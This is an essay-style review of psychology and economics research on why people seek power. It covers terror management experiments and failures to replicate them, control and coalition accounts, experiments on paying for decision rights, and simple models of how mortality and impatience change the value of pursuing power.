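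A proper test of the power result would have to be large, because the result is a difference between men and women. If the reminder raises men's interest in power by 0.36 standard deviations and has no effect on women's, a researcher would need about 240 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in men alone. Having the same chance of showing that men respond *more than women do* would take about 970 people, or more than 4,000 if the effect in men is only 0.17. The study should also measure behaviour, for instance by letting participants choose between leading a group task and joining it, where leading takes extra time.

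### What a null result leaves standing

A short writing task about death can fail to change behaviour even if awareness of death strongly influences it. Similarly, if an economist reminded half of an office how much they earn, they might do no more work that day than the others, but pay could still be the reason everybody came in. The participants in both groups of a terror management experiment have known for years that they will die. If that knowledge shaped their ambitions, it did so long before the experiment, and a few minutes of writing may add almost nothing.

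This defence is reasonable, but it also undermines much of the published support for the theory, which came from the same kind of task that may have been too weak in Many Labs 4. Anyone who says that a few minutes of writing cannot affect people has to explain why it seemed to affect them so often in small studies. The obvious explanation is selective publication, and it means those studies no longer count as evidence. Supporters can still believe that lifelong awareness of death drives ambition, but they can no longer cite several hundred successful experiments as the reason to believe it. That leaves the theory closer to what Becker offered, an interpretation of human striving that fits many familiar facts but has not passed a strict test.

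The null results fit both the instrumental and the evolutionary explanations, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other. They are also weak evidence against a link between death and ambition in particular, because judging an anti-American essay is very different from deciding to run for office.

A more informative study would change people's contact with death for months instead of minutes. Trainee doctors often rotate between departments, so a hospital could randomly assign them to wards where patients die often or rarely. A researcher could then count how many from each group apply for positions of authority over the next few years. If the trainees from the wards with more deaths applied more often, that would be better evidence for the theory than results from word puzzles. The cause would still be uncertain, because doctors who watch patients die despite treatment also learn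 how little control they have, and that might lead them to seek authority even if fear of death doesn't.

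## Is it death that the reminders threaten, or control?

Even if death reminders have some real effects, smaller than psychologists once believed, death itself might not be the cause. A person who writes about dying is also writing about an event they cannot prevent, at a time they cannot know, which will separate them from everyone who might help them. The comparison group writes about dental pain, which is unpleasant but ends, and the patient can go home to their family. If the two groups behave differently, any of these differences between the topics could be responsible.

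Terror management researchers have tried harsher comparisons. *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2007) lists experiments in which the comparison group thought about intense pain, paralysis, social exclusion, failing an exam, uncertainty or the death of a loved one. Paralysis is the most useful of these because it takes away a great deal of control without causing death. If thinking about paralysis had no effect, that would count against lost control as the cause. But the typical experiment in this literature was too small to distinguish a topic with no effect from one with half the effect of thinking about death. Hart (2014) also notes that, in neighbouring theories, threats other than death produce the same defences.

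### Death as such and a death one chooses

In 2008 Fritsche, Jonas and Fankhänel tested the role of control by asking some German participants to think simply about their own death and others to think about a death they would determine themselves. *The possibility of self-determined death eliminates mortality salience effects* (Du, Fritsche and colleagues, 2016) reports that only the thought of an uncontrollable death increased worldview defence in that study. If the prospect of no longer existing caused the defence, both groups should have shown it. Du and colleagues found the same difference in the United States and China.

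Fritsche and Jonas also worked on the later studies, so a replication by an independent team would add more than those studies do. Besides giving control, choosing one's death settles the date, leaves time for goodbyes and probably brings to mind somebody very ill, for whom death would be a relief. Researchers could add a group who imagine dying on a known date from an incurable disease, so that they have certainty about the date without control over it.

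Terror management theorists can accept the result by treating a sense of control as one more protection against the fear of death. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Self-determination buffers against death anxiety and enhances well-being*, describes an experiment by Vail and Horner that supports this. The 119 participants unscrambled sentences about either self-determination or being controlled, and wrote about either death or dental pain. Writing about death made people more anxious about it, but less so if their sentences had concerned self-determination. Wanting to run one's own life is different from wanting power over others, though. According to the control account, people instead react to thoughts of death largely because dying is a complete loss of control.

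One way to separate fear of death from loss of control is to threaten control without mentioning death. *You're Either With Us or Against Us* (Rankin and Hunter, 2017) did this with 95 students in New Zealand. One group answered the usual questions about death, another recalled an event over which they had no control, and the rest wrote about a painful dental procedure. After a distraction, the students answered questions about their self-esteem and how far powerful people determined what happened to them, then rated New Zealanders and Asians on 20 pairs of traits, such as fair and unfair. Possible scores ran from 20 to 180. All three groups preferred New Zealanders, by about 17 points after the death questions, 16 after recalling lost control and 9 after writing about dental pain.

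Among students who had written about death, those with higher self-esteem gave New Zealanders higher ratings, and sense of control made no clear difference once Rankin and Hunter accounted for self-esteem. Among students who had recalled losing control, those who felt least in control rated New Zealanders highest, and self-esteem made no clear difference. Rankin and Hunter conclude that the two threats increase favouritism through separate mechanisms, which would mean that death reminders do not work by threatening control.

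This evidence is thin, because chance could easily have produced the differences in favouritism between the three groups (p = 0.28), and the evidence for separate routes consists of correlations among about thirty people each. The correlation with self-esteem is also hard to square with terror management theory, since earlier experiments found that people with high self-esteem defend their worldview *less* after a death reminder. The correlation with control is easier to explain, since people who feel powerless have more to gain from belonging to a strong group.

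Experiments on religion more directly support the idea that reminders of death and of lost control affect people by separate routes. *The same, only different* (Holbrook and Fessler, 2015) describes research in which reminders of lost control strengthened belief in God when the researchers presented God as a controller, but not as a creator. Reminders of death strengthened belief in God without any mention of control. They also made mostly Christian participants more inclined to believe in shamanic ancestral spirits, whom they were unlikely to expect help from. Perhaps people who feel powerless want someone to take charge, while people who think about dying want to believe that something survives.

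### Uncertainty and broken expectations

The psychologist Kees van den Bos argues that people find it hard to bear uncertainty about themselves and their future, and that it makes them care more about fairness and shared values. In an experiment published in 2001, he adapted the standard death questions to ask students what emotions being uncertain aroused in them and what would happen to them physically as they felt uncertain. Some students could then give their opinion on a decision that affected them, while others could not. Students who had written about uncertainty reacted more strongly to whether they had been allowed a say. Van den Bos and a colleague had already found that death reminders strengthened reactions to fairness, so the death questions may work by reminding people how little they know about their future.

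Landau and colleagues, however, count uncertainty among the topics that do not have the same effects as reminders of death. The two sides may mean different things by "uncertainty". Holbrook and Fessler point out that van den Bos separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about one's own prospects or moral character. A student waiting for an exam mark is uncertain about a fact, while a student who wonders whether anyone will ever employ her is uncertain about her prospects. Holbrook and Fessler suspect that "certainty" is too vague for a specific mental defence to protect, and would prefer to study particular worries, such as money. The uncertainty account also fits ambition poorly, because running for office is risky and a person who wanted certainty would do better with a safe job and a pension.

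Heine, Proulx and Vohs proposed a broader explanation in 2006. They argued that people expect the world to fit together in certain ways, and that when something violates one expectation, people hold more firmly to other beliefs, even unrelated ones. They counted death as one such violation because it cuts people off from everything that gives them a place in the world.

Proulx and Heine tested this in 2008 with a harmless violation. Partway through a session, a second experimenter in the same clothes replaced the first, and most participants did not notice. They still set higher bail for an imaginary prostitute than people whose experimenter had stayed the same, much as people did after thinking about death. The Tucson judges had made the same kind of judgement in the first terror management experiment. Holbrook and Fessler report that semantic anomalies, such as nonsensical word pairs, had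 a similar effect.

If these results hold up, people can become more punitive without any fear of death, though fear of death could still be another cause. Different threats can produce the same response, so Holbrook and Fessler recommend measuring responses that suit one threat better than another. For example, trouble in a relationship should make people want to be close to their partner more than a death reminder does, while a death reminder should do more to strengthen belief in a pleasant afterlife. Setting a stranger's bail solves neither problem, so bail amounts are weak evidence of which threat is at work. The desire for power would be a better measure, since power gives people control but doesn't help them explain a swapped experimenter.

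### Why selection would calm a useful fear

Evolutionary psychologists have raised an objection that would matter even if only thoughts of death had these effects. In a 1997 commentary on the theory, David Buss argued that psychologists cannot understand anxiety or self-esteem without asking what each is for, just as medical researchers would struggle without knowing that the liver filters toxins. Anxiety keeps animals away from cliffs and predators, so Navarrete and Fessler in 2005, and Kirkpatrick and Navarrete in 2006, asked why natural selection would have favoured a way of calming it. An ancestor whose pride in his tribe made him worry less about lions would have been easier prey. If knowledge of death had caused a paralysing dread, selection could have weakened the dread directly.

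According to Landau and colleagues, Navarrete and Fessler also rejected the idea of a general survival instinct. An animal has to run from a fire, keep still when a hawk passes and find water in a drought, so selection should have built separate responses to separate dangers. Navarrete and Fessler added that cultural worldviews often frighten people. For example, believing in hell or witches gives people more to be anxious about.

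Their alternative, coalitional psychology, starts from the many dangers that our ancestors could survive only with help. People in trouble had good reason to show loyalty to potential helpers, for instance by praising their group or condemning its critics. Death would then be only one of many problems that make people seek allies. *Anxiety and Intergroup Bias* (Navarrete, Kurzban and colleagues, 2004) reported four experiments from two cultures in which worldview defence appeared without a reminder of death. Terror management theorists could reply that being alone makes people think of dying, but Holbrook and Fessler note that thoughts of isolation increased bias towards the group without bringing death to mind.

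In *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges* (2005), Navarrete found that Costa Ricans who imagined being socially isolated, or needing others' help with a shared task, gave more support to their group's ideology, but those who thought about death did not. Navarrete found the same pattern in an American sample. However, Holbrook and Fessler say that thoughts of isolation provoked worldview defence in rural Costa Rica but not in Los Angeles, perhaps because isolation is more threatening in a collectivist culture.

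Landau and colleagues, who include the theory's three founders, reply that Navarrete and Fessler define an instinct so narrowly that humans would have no instinct for language or social life. This is a good reply because terror management theory requires only that people have many tendencies that help keep them alive, rather than a single survival instinct, and that they understand these will all eventually fail.

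Research also suggests that the fear of death stays useful. Immediately after a reminder of death, before the symbolic defences appear, people say they intend to exercise more and protect themselves from the sun. In one experiment, participants took a placebo that the researchers said would either block anxiety or improve memory. A death reminder increased worldview defence in people who expected a better memory, but not in those who expected to feel no anxiety. This is some of the better evidence that anxiety plays a part. But losing control could also make people anxious, so the result does not show what they were anxious about.

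Some other findings that Landau and colleagues cite fit the critics' view better. After a reminder of death and a delay, people whose self-esteem depended on having a tan intended to use *less* sun protection. People who took pride in their driving drove more dangerously. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured a defence against the fear of death that made death more likely. Such behaviour could be a by-product of abilities that were useful in other ways, which is how terror management theorists already explain death anxiety. But in that case, evolutionary theory is compatible with the defence without giving a reason to expect it.

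Landau and colleagues also argue that coalitional psychology is too general, because it allows a wide range of threats to trigger an even wider range of judgements in support of unspecified coalitions. They cite an experiment that is harder to explain with that theory. Some participants read that near-death experiences prove that consciousness survives death, and others read that such experiences come from the brain shutting down. Thinking about death then made those who had read the brain explanation more willing to believe a flattering description of their own personality, but had no such effect on those who had read that consciousness survives death.

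The coalition account does not obviously explain the difference, since someone who needs allies today needs them whether or not there is an afterlife. The control and uncertainty accounts explain it better. A person who expects to survive death can hope to go on acting, and has some idea of what happens next.

### What a turn to power would then mean

In Belmi and Pfeffer's experiments, men who had written about death reported more interest in acquiring power. If this was because writing about death made them feel less in control, they may have wanted power mainly to regain control rather than for symbolic immortality. The mortality explanation would then be close to the instrumental one.

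The two explanations are most similar if threats matter because they interrupt goals. In *Threat and defense*, Jonas, McGregor and colleagues look for a common motivational process behind reactions to mortality, uncertainty, lost control and meaninglessness. In McGregor's own theory, as Holbrook and Fessler describe it, a threat to a person's goal causes anxiety and stops them from pursuing it. The person then recovers by committing more strongly to that goal or another one. Death threatens almost every goal a person has, so it should be an especially powerful interruption.

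Research on threats to control that don't involve death also suggests that people look for ways to act. *Striving for group agency* (Stollberg et al., 2015) argues that people can feel they have an effect on the world through a group as well as alone, and that threats to personal control make groups capable of action more attractive. *To change, but not to preserve!* (2024) reports that people whose sense of control was threatened conformed more to group norms that favoured change, but not to those that favoured the status quo. If they had only been defending a familiar worldview, they should have conformed more to the status quo norms too.

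But people can want to *feel* in control without gaining any control. A promotion can't prevent death, so a man who applies for one after a funeral can't be solving the problem that upset him. He may want real influence over the things he can still change, which would fit the instrumental argument. Or he may want the feeling of influence because it calms him, in which case the explanation is still much like terror management theory, except that the fear is of lacking control rather than of dying.

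A lottery could help to distinguish the wish to feel in control from the wish for actual results. Researchers could offer people either one ticket with numbers they choose themselves or two tickets with random numbers. Choosing the numbers may feel like control, but having two tickets doubles the chance of winning. If a death reminder made more people choose the single ticket, it would have increased their wish to feel in control relative to their wish to win.

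The coalition account best explains why both men and women in Belmi and Pfeffer's experiments reported being more generous after thinking about death. Generosity is a sensible way to win allies, whereas trying to dominate people may drive them away. Because allies are useful for almost any goal, winning them through generosity would also make instrumental sense, even if people felt only a wish for company.

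A larger version of Belmi and Pfeffer's experiment could test the explanations against one another. Each man would write about death in general, a death he chooses, a non-fatal loss of control, being abandoned by his friends, or dental pain. If losing control makes men want power, writing about the non-fatal loss should increase their interest in power, and writing about the chosen death should have little effect. If death itself is responsible, both groups that write about death should want more power than the others.

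## Do people want power as a means or for its own sake?

People who want power only for what it brings them should stop making sacrifices for it once it brings nothing more. Adam Smith thought that some people wanted it for its own sake. He told students at Glasgow in the 1760s that a democracy of slave holders would never abolish slavery, because of "the love of domination and authority". But slavery also made slave holders rich, so their refusal to give it up would not show that they loved domination. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to measure how much people value making a decision, apart from what the decision earns them.

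### The price of keeping a decision

One player in each pair, the principal, began with the right to run a project and could keep that right or pass it to the other player, the agent. Whoever then held the right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. That player also chose how much effort to pay for, which set the project's chance of success. Both players earned more if the project succeeded.

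Bartling and colleagues asked the principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. They would have learned little from a simple yes or no, because she might refuse to delegate out of distrust of the agent or dislike of risk. The agent separately committed to an effort, and took over only if it reached her minimum. She had no reason to misstate that minimum, whatever she expected of the agent. If she would accept 60% but demanded 70%, she might keep a decision that she would rather have left to an agent who had chosen 65%.

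A principal finds keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive at her minimum, and each option is a lottery in money terms. Later in the experiment, the principals valued both lotteries by giving the certain sum they considered as good as each one, without being reminded where the lotteries came from. If a principal valued the delegation lottery more highly, the right to decide must have been worth the difference to her, because she had treated the two options as equal.

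Suppose a principal earns 100 points if the project fails, 200 if her own version succeeds and 150 if the agent's version succeeds. If she keeps the decision, she pays 25 points for a 50% chance of success, so she averages 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 125. If she delegates, the agent picks his own version and pays for the effort. She is willing to delegate only if the agent offers at least an 80% chance of success, which would earn her an average of 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140. If she values lotteries at their averages, the right to decide is worth 15 points to her, or 12% of what she earns by keeping it. If she cared only about money, she would delegate to any agent offering more than a 50% chance.

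In the experiment, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average, and most of them put a positive value on deciding. The result held across ten versions of the game with different payoffs, and people who paid a lot to decide in one version tended to do so in others. The premium was larger when more money was at stake. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and found closely matching results for individuals. They found no overall difference between individuals and teams.

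The finding that people pay a premium to keep a decision has a record of replication that most experiments reminding people of death lack. But a principal who kept the decision controlled both her own earnings and the agent's, and also avoided having the agent control hers. We can't tell from the size of the premium which of these she was paying for.

### Running one's own life

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) studied only control over one's own earnings. Students previewed quiz questions that they or a partner would answer later, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then chose whether to bet on one of their own questions or one of their partner's, and won $20 if the answer was correct. A student who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 65% would expect $12 from betting on herself and $13 from betting on her partner, so betting on herself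 would cost her $1 in expected winnings.

To earn as much as possible by their own estimates, the students should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They did so in 64.9%, and on average gave up between 8% and 15% of what they expected to earn. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the 56.4% figure is based on the students' own estimates, which would already reflect any overconfidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens and colleagues reported that the most common premium students paid to bet on themselves was zero. They also found little sign that the premium shrank when students knew more about their partners, so they were probably not just avoiding the less familiar bet.

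A bet on oneself and a bet on somebody else both pay $20 or nothing, so betting on oneself does not widen the range of possible outcomes. The students who paid to bet on themselves seem to have wanted their earnings to depend on themselves rather than on somebody else.

*Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) describes an experiment in which players bid for the right to make a choice that affected their own pay and another player's. Across rounds, the researchers varied how much this right let the bidder determine her own outcome, determine the other player's, or stop the other player from determining hers. Beyond the money it would earn them, players valued the right at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of players, depending on the analysis. There was only weak evidence that they enjoyed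 power over the other player.

Results from other experiments are mixed. When economists ran the delegation game in France and Japan, neither the wish to affect another person nor the wish to avoid being affected explained the premium. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis, found that people who valued self-determination tended to value decision rights more. A preference for non-interference predicted a higher value only when people could lose money.

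Power can bring both influence over others and freedom from their influence, and psychologists have also compared the two. Across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced their power as freedom wanted power more, but experiencing it as influence did not predict wanting it. Gaining freedom satisfied the desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

This is like offering a clerk the salary without the promotion. If people stop wanting a powerful position once they have the freedom it would give them, they wanted the position as a means. The result for influence is harder to interpret by itself, because some desires grow when people satisfy them, as when a gambler who wins may want to keep playing. But if people had mainly wanted influence, those who experienced power as influence should at least have wanted it more.

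*Power and Choice* argues that power over others and choice in one's own life can substitute for each other because both serve a need for personal control. If so, an employee who can't choose her hours or projects should be more eager to become a manager than an equally ambitious colleague who can choose them.

Freedom from others is also power in the broad sense, because a person nobody can overrule can bring about more outcomes. So these studies show only that many people may seek power over *others* to keep their own options open, not that they have no interest in power. This fits both the instrumental argument and the proposal that people are born with a general liking for open options and learn to value rank because it provides them.

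### Paying to decide what others get

Some people nevertheless pay for power over others even when it cannot affect their own freedom. In *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019), two players would normally receive $12.30 each. One could give up to $2 of her own pay for the right to set the other's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. To test whether she did this out of generosity or spite, the researchers later had her choose between two fixed outcomes, the one she had bought and the one in which both received $12.30.

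Suppose a player paid 50 cents to raise her partner's pay to $15. If she wanted her partner to have $15, she should accept the same outcome when someone else offers it. About 28% of players paid to choose but rejected the outcomes they had chosen when someone else offered them, and showed no sign of caring about their partner's pay. Including players who cared about both power and their partner's pay, about 36% valued power for its own sake. About 47% cared only about their own money.

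The players who wanted only the power set their partners' pay at almost every level allowed. Hardly anyone behaved this way when the recipient was a charity, although the range of choices was the same, so the attraction was not just having more options. The pattern also nearly disappeared when the fee bought only a random change in the partner's pay. These people apparently wanted to decide what happened to another person.

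Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power*, tested a broader group of people in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States. They first found two ways of dividing money between two strangers that each participant considered equally good. For example, someone might have no preference between giving both strangers 2,000 points and giving one 3,000 and the other 1,500. The participant could then pay to make this decision for two new strangers or leave it to somebody else. Nobody else saw the choice, so it could not win the participant admiration.

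Of the 1,514 people in the main analysis, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. Men and women did not differ, although in Belmi and Pfeffer's experiments only men wanted more power after writing about death. People who would pay more to decide tended to care less about equality and to look more favourably on strong leaders who ignore parliament.

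The method depends on participants having no preference between the two divisions, since anyone who slightly preferred one would have a reason to pay just to get it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz repeated the analysis with the 1,005 people whose earlier choices were perfectly consistent, and the average payment fell only slightly, from 49.9 points to 43.9.

But 49.9 points were worth only about 4 pence. Even the people who wanted to decide would pay only about 14 pence on average, from an endowment of £1.67. Such small sums can show that a preference exists, but not that it is strong enough to make anyone give up free time to run for office. Gomez-Martinez and Herz note that they did not compare its strength with that of practical reasons for wanting power.

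In one game in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), players could spend up to $2 to change a partner's score in points that were worth nothing. Many spent as much as they did when they could change their partner's real earnings. The main exception was the 10% of players who only ever lowered their partners' earnings. Among them, those who had played for money first bought much less power over the worthless points, presumably because they wanted to do harm.

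Players also chose how much power to buy, and the more they spent, the further they could change their partner's result. Gidseg (2026) reports in *Allures of Power Data*, the latest version of the work, that 49% bought more than they needed for the change they made, and that 86% showed at least one sign of valuing power for its own sake. The 86% figure is generous because a single sign was enough. People with little else to do in a laboratory may also buy some power out of curiosity. In the earlier version, 37% of players raised their partner's result in some rounds and lowered it in others, which could reflect a love of deciding or just boredom. Gidseg accepts that she can't fully rule out other explanations.

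Players in Gidseg's experiment paid no more for power when their partners would learn who had decided their earnings. If players had wanted power mainly for standing, being known as the person in charge should have made it more attractive. Gidseg cautions that the way she informed partners may have been too weak to have an effect. Still, this result and the private choices in the six-country study are hard to explain if people seek power only to be admired.

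### A habit or a drive?

The evidence that people want status for its own sake covers much more of life than these games do. Anderson and colleagues required that a fundamental motive not derive from another motive. For status, they also required that gaining or losing it affect people's well-being and health over the long term, that people work to gain and protect it, and that the desire for it exist across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They concluded that the desire for status meets these conditions.

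The desire for power over others seems less universal, because many people would pay nothing for it or would pay to avoid it. Even a universal desire may not be innate. People everywhere could learn to want respect, for example, because it brings help and information in every society.

The same explanation could apply to control. Children learn early that they are more likely to get the sandwich they like if they choose it themselves. After thousands of such experiences, they may value choosing even when it makes no difference, just as someone who grew up in a cold house may keep closing doors in a hotel where the heating is free. A single laboratory session is unlikely to undo a habit of valuing choice.

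This reply is plausible, but it changes the instrumental explanation. For a person who pays for control after being told that it will bring nothing, control has become a final goal, or something very like one, and the person is not reasoning about means and ends at that moment. The usefulness of control would explain how the person acquired the desire during their life, much as the evolutionary account uses the past usefulness of rank to explain an inherited desire.

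Some existing results bear on whether the desire is learned. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium was higher when the principal's interests were closer to the agent's. If people had learned to keep decisions because others use them badly, we would expect the opposite. The charity result is also hard to explain as a general habit of holding on to choices, though people could have learned that they benefit specifically from controlling other people.

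Differences between countries suggest that experience matters. In the six-country study, Mexicans would pay on average more than three times as much as Americans for power over others. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread in nine countries but varied greatly in strength. The differences seemed to be related to attitudes to unequal power, not to how individualistic a country was. Still, an evolved drive can vary with upbringing, just as everyone gets hungry but people learn to like different foods.

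In a better test, people would play the delegation game every day for several months with agents who always decided better than they did, so that keeping control never helped them. A learned premium on control should shrink, at least within the game, while an evolved one might persist, just as people can drink diet cola for years and still like sweet things. Persistence would be weaker evidence than shrinking, though, because some learned habits last a long time without any reward.

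Researchers could run a stricter test on animals, because they can control what animals learn from birth. Some rats could grow up getting better food when they chose between two levers, and others when they had no choice. If both groups later preferred having a choice when the food was the same, learning that choice brings better food could not fully explain the preference. This would be evidence that rats have a drive for control in general, but not that they have a drive for power over other rats.

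Whether people learn to like power or inherit the liking could also affect what they do after retirement. A former manager who learned to like being in charge because it got things done may gradually lose interest in committees that decide nothing, while one who inherited the liking may keep joining them.

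## How a finite life changes the value of power, and why people want a legacy

If people want power as a means to other ends, a shorter life should make them less willing to work for it, whereas terror management theory predicts that it would make them more willing.

### A risk of death works like impatience

Suppose an agent has the same chance *s* of surviving each period and cares only about what it enjoys while alive. It receives a reward *t* periods away only if it survives that long, which happens with probability *s*ᵗ, so a reward of 10 is worth 10*s*ᵗ to it now. A discount factor shrinks later rewards in the same way, so a perfectly patient agent with a survival chance of 0.9 should make the same choices as an immortal one with a discount factor of 0.9. If an agent is both mortal and impatient, its effective discount factor is its survival chance multiplied by its original discount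 factor.

Now suppose the agent enjoys 1 unit per period. It could instead give up all enjoyment for five periods to gain power, and then enjoy 3 units per period for as long as it lives. If it carries on, it can expect a total of 1 + *s* + *s*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *s*). If it seeks power, it gets nothing unless it survives the five periods, so it can expect 3*s*⁵/(1 − *s*). Seeking power is the better choice only if 3*s*⁵ is greater than 1, which means *s* must be above about 0.80. With a survival chance of 0.9, the agent can expect 17.7 units from seeking power and 10 from carrying on, but with a survival chance of 0.7, it can expect only 1.7 from seeking power and 3.3 from carrying on.

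If the periods are years, a survival chance of 0.80 means an average of five more years of life. Few people under 80 face a 20% yearly risk of death, so the chance of dying is a poor reason for a healthy thirty-year-old not to spend five years gaining power. It matters more for slower projects. If the same power took twenty years to gain, the yearly survival chance would have to be above about 0.95.

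A known date of death discourages investment more than an uncertain one with the same average lifespan. An agent that will certainly die after seven periods gets 7 units by carrying on and 6 by seeking power, so it would have to live at least eight periods to gain more by seeking power. An agent whose uncertain lifespan averages just over five periods already breaks even, because it might live much longer.

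Mortality also limits the theorem that most goals favour power, because the theorem is strongest for very patient agents. Turner and colleagues show that an action that gains power for a perfectly patient agent also gains power for one that is patient enough, but a high risk of death can make an agent too impatient for this result to apply.

### When danger makes power more valuable

In that example, power did nothing to keep the agent alive. Suppose instead that power brings no extra enjoyment but removes every risk of death except a background risk of 2% per period. The agent still has to give up five periods of enjoyment to get it.

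| Risk of death per period without power | Expected enjoyment from carrying on | Expected enjoyment from seeking power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 45.2 |
| 4% | 25 | 40.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 29.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |

At a risk of 2%, power removes no danger, so the agent wastes five periods seeking it. At 10%, seeking power nearly triples the agent's expected payoff. At 50%, the agent will probably die before it gains any power, so it does better to enjoy what it has. Danger therefore raises the value of power if power can remove the danger and the agent is likely to live long enough to get it. Danger can lower that value if it comes from the attempt to gain power, as when a prince claims a throne and is killed by rivals who would otherwise have ignored him.

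On the instrumental view, whether a threat to someone's life makes him want power more therefore depends on the threat. A miner in a dangerous pit has an extra reason to want a promotion to foreman if it would let him work above ground. A miner with an incurable disease has less reason to want it than his healthy colleagues, unless he wants the money for his family. Under terror management theory, both men should strive harder for whatever makes them feel valuable, because both are closer to death.

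### What people do when they expect to live longer

Education is a form of power in the broad sense, because it expands what a person can do. It takes years to acquire and then brings benefits throughout a working life, so the instrumental argument implies that people should get more of it when they expect to live longer.

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, tested this in Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 births between 1946 and 1953. Women had about five children each, so a girl's lifetime risk of dying this way had been roughly 9%. Boys faced no such risk, so they served as a comparison group. In districts where the danger fell further, girls' schooling rose more relative to boys'. Each extra year of life expectancy added about 0.11 years of school. The fall in the number of orphans was much too small to explain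 the gain. Nobody surveyed families about the risks they perceived, but Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney think people probably noticed that such a common cause of death had nearly disappeared.

A study from Malawi measured how long people expected to live. In 2004 the government began to offer free drugs that keep people with HIV alive, at existing clinics. Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, compared people who lived at different distances from these clinics, before and after the drugs arrived. Halving the distance, a cut of about 6 kilometres for the average person, raised life expectancy as people themselves estimated it by 6.0 years, the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points, and children's schooling by 0.3 years.

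The effects were similar among people without HIV. The drugs could not have improved their health, but they too could now expect to live longer if they became infected. Spending did not rise on clothes, or on seed and fertiliser, which pay off within a season. We would expect this pattern if people were responding to a longer future. But Baranov and Kohler can't rule out that part of the result came from better mental health as the stress of the epidemic eased. The increase in savings is weaker evidence than the increase in schooling, because in economic theory a longer expected life can either raise or lower savings. Someone who expects to live to an old age without earnings needs to save more, but someone who expects more years of healthy work may need to save less.

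In both countries, people invested more when death became less of a threat. This counts against the view that fear of death drives people to accumulate things in general. Terror management theorists could reply that schooling is not a bid for glory, and that parents in both countries made many of the decisions for their children. That is a fair reply, but it leaves a large part of what people do to gain power over their circumstances outside the theory.

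People with less future to lose should also take more risks with their lives. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney cite research by the economist Emily Oster, who found that people did more to avoid HIV where other causes of death, such as malaria, were rarer. In *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2013) studied 406 older people without dementia and found that those who discounted future rewards more steeply were more likely to die during the next five years. Perhaps they sensed that they had less time left. But illness might also make people impatient, and impatient people may take worse care of themselves.

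All these choices depend on the risk people *think* they face. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. In a standard model of saving, these beliefs made the young save 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and made retired people spend their savings 27% more slowly. A working-paper version attributes the errors to the causes of death most prominent in people's minds at each age.

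### A reminder is not a forecast

Writing an essay about her own death doesn't normally change a healthy student's risk of dying or give her a reason to revise her estimate of it. If she becomes more or less patient afterwards, a change in her estimated chance of survival can't explain it, unless the essay made some cause of death seem more likely.

*Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* (Kelley and Schmeichel, 2015) tested whether thoughts of death make people favor the present or value the future in which their achievements will live on. 118 students wrote about either death or dental pain, then chose between $50 now and larger sums in three months. On average, those who had written about death would wait for $66.67, while the others needed $72.84.

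Both figures are far too high to be explained by the risk of dying. A few extra cents would compensate a 21-year-old for the chance of dying within three months, but even the more patient group wanted nearly $17. Most everyday impatience must therefore have another cause.

*Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* (Tunney and Raybould, 2022) repeated the experiment with 189 people in a preregistered study and did not find the same difference between the groups. If anything, those who had written about death were less patient, although chance could explain that (p = 0.09). Tunney and Raybould also found that the original paper had miscalculated some discount rates, scoring students who refused every delayed offer as more than perfectly patient. Correcting this made the original effect slightly larger, so the mistake does not explain why the two experiments disagree.

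A fake newspaper article about rising violence is closer to a forecast, since readers may conclude that they are in more danger. An American team reported that such an article made people who had grown up poor take more risks and prefer quick rewards, and had the opposite effect on people who had grown up rich. In *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, Pepper, Corby and colleagues (2017) failed to find this pattern in three British studies, with 72, 159 and 162 participants. Their version of the article may have been weaker, since in a pilot test it did less than the original to make the world seem unpredictable. Even so, there is much better evidence that lasting changes in real danger affect planning than that a few minutes of reading or writing do.

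### Caring about a world one will not see

The arithmetic changes if an agent cares about what happens after its death. Suppose a woman has a 70% chance of surviving each year. She can enjoy herself, for an expected 3.3 units of benefit, or spend five years founding a school that will then give its pupils 3 units a year. The school has a 2% chance of closing each year, so once open it provides an expected 150 units. She has about a 17% chance of living to open it, so the plan is worth about 25 units to the pupils. If a unit for them matters to her at least about an eighth as much as a unit for herself, she should found the school.

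Her death can stop her from finishing the school, but it takes nothing away from the school once it is open. If a colleague could finish the work, her short life would hardly count against the plan. A person with little time left should therefore shift effort from power she would use herself to things that will outlast her, if she cares about them. Terror management theorists expect the same shift for a different reason, so an increase in legacy-building late in life does not help us decide between the two explanations.

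Seeking a legacy is harder to understand in someone who cares only about their own experiences. If they found a school, they will not experience its success after they die. They might still enjoy looking forward to it, or use the promise of a legacy to gain something now. An old man who tells his nephews that he has not finished his will may get more visits, in which case the will gives him power over them.

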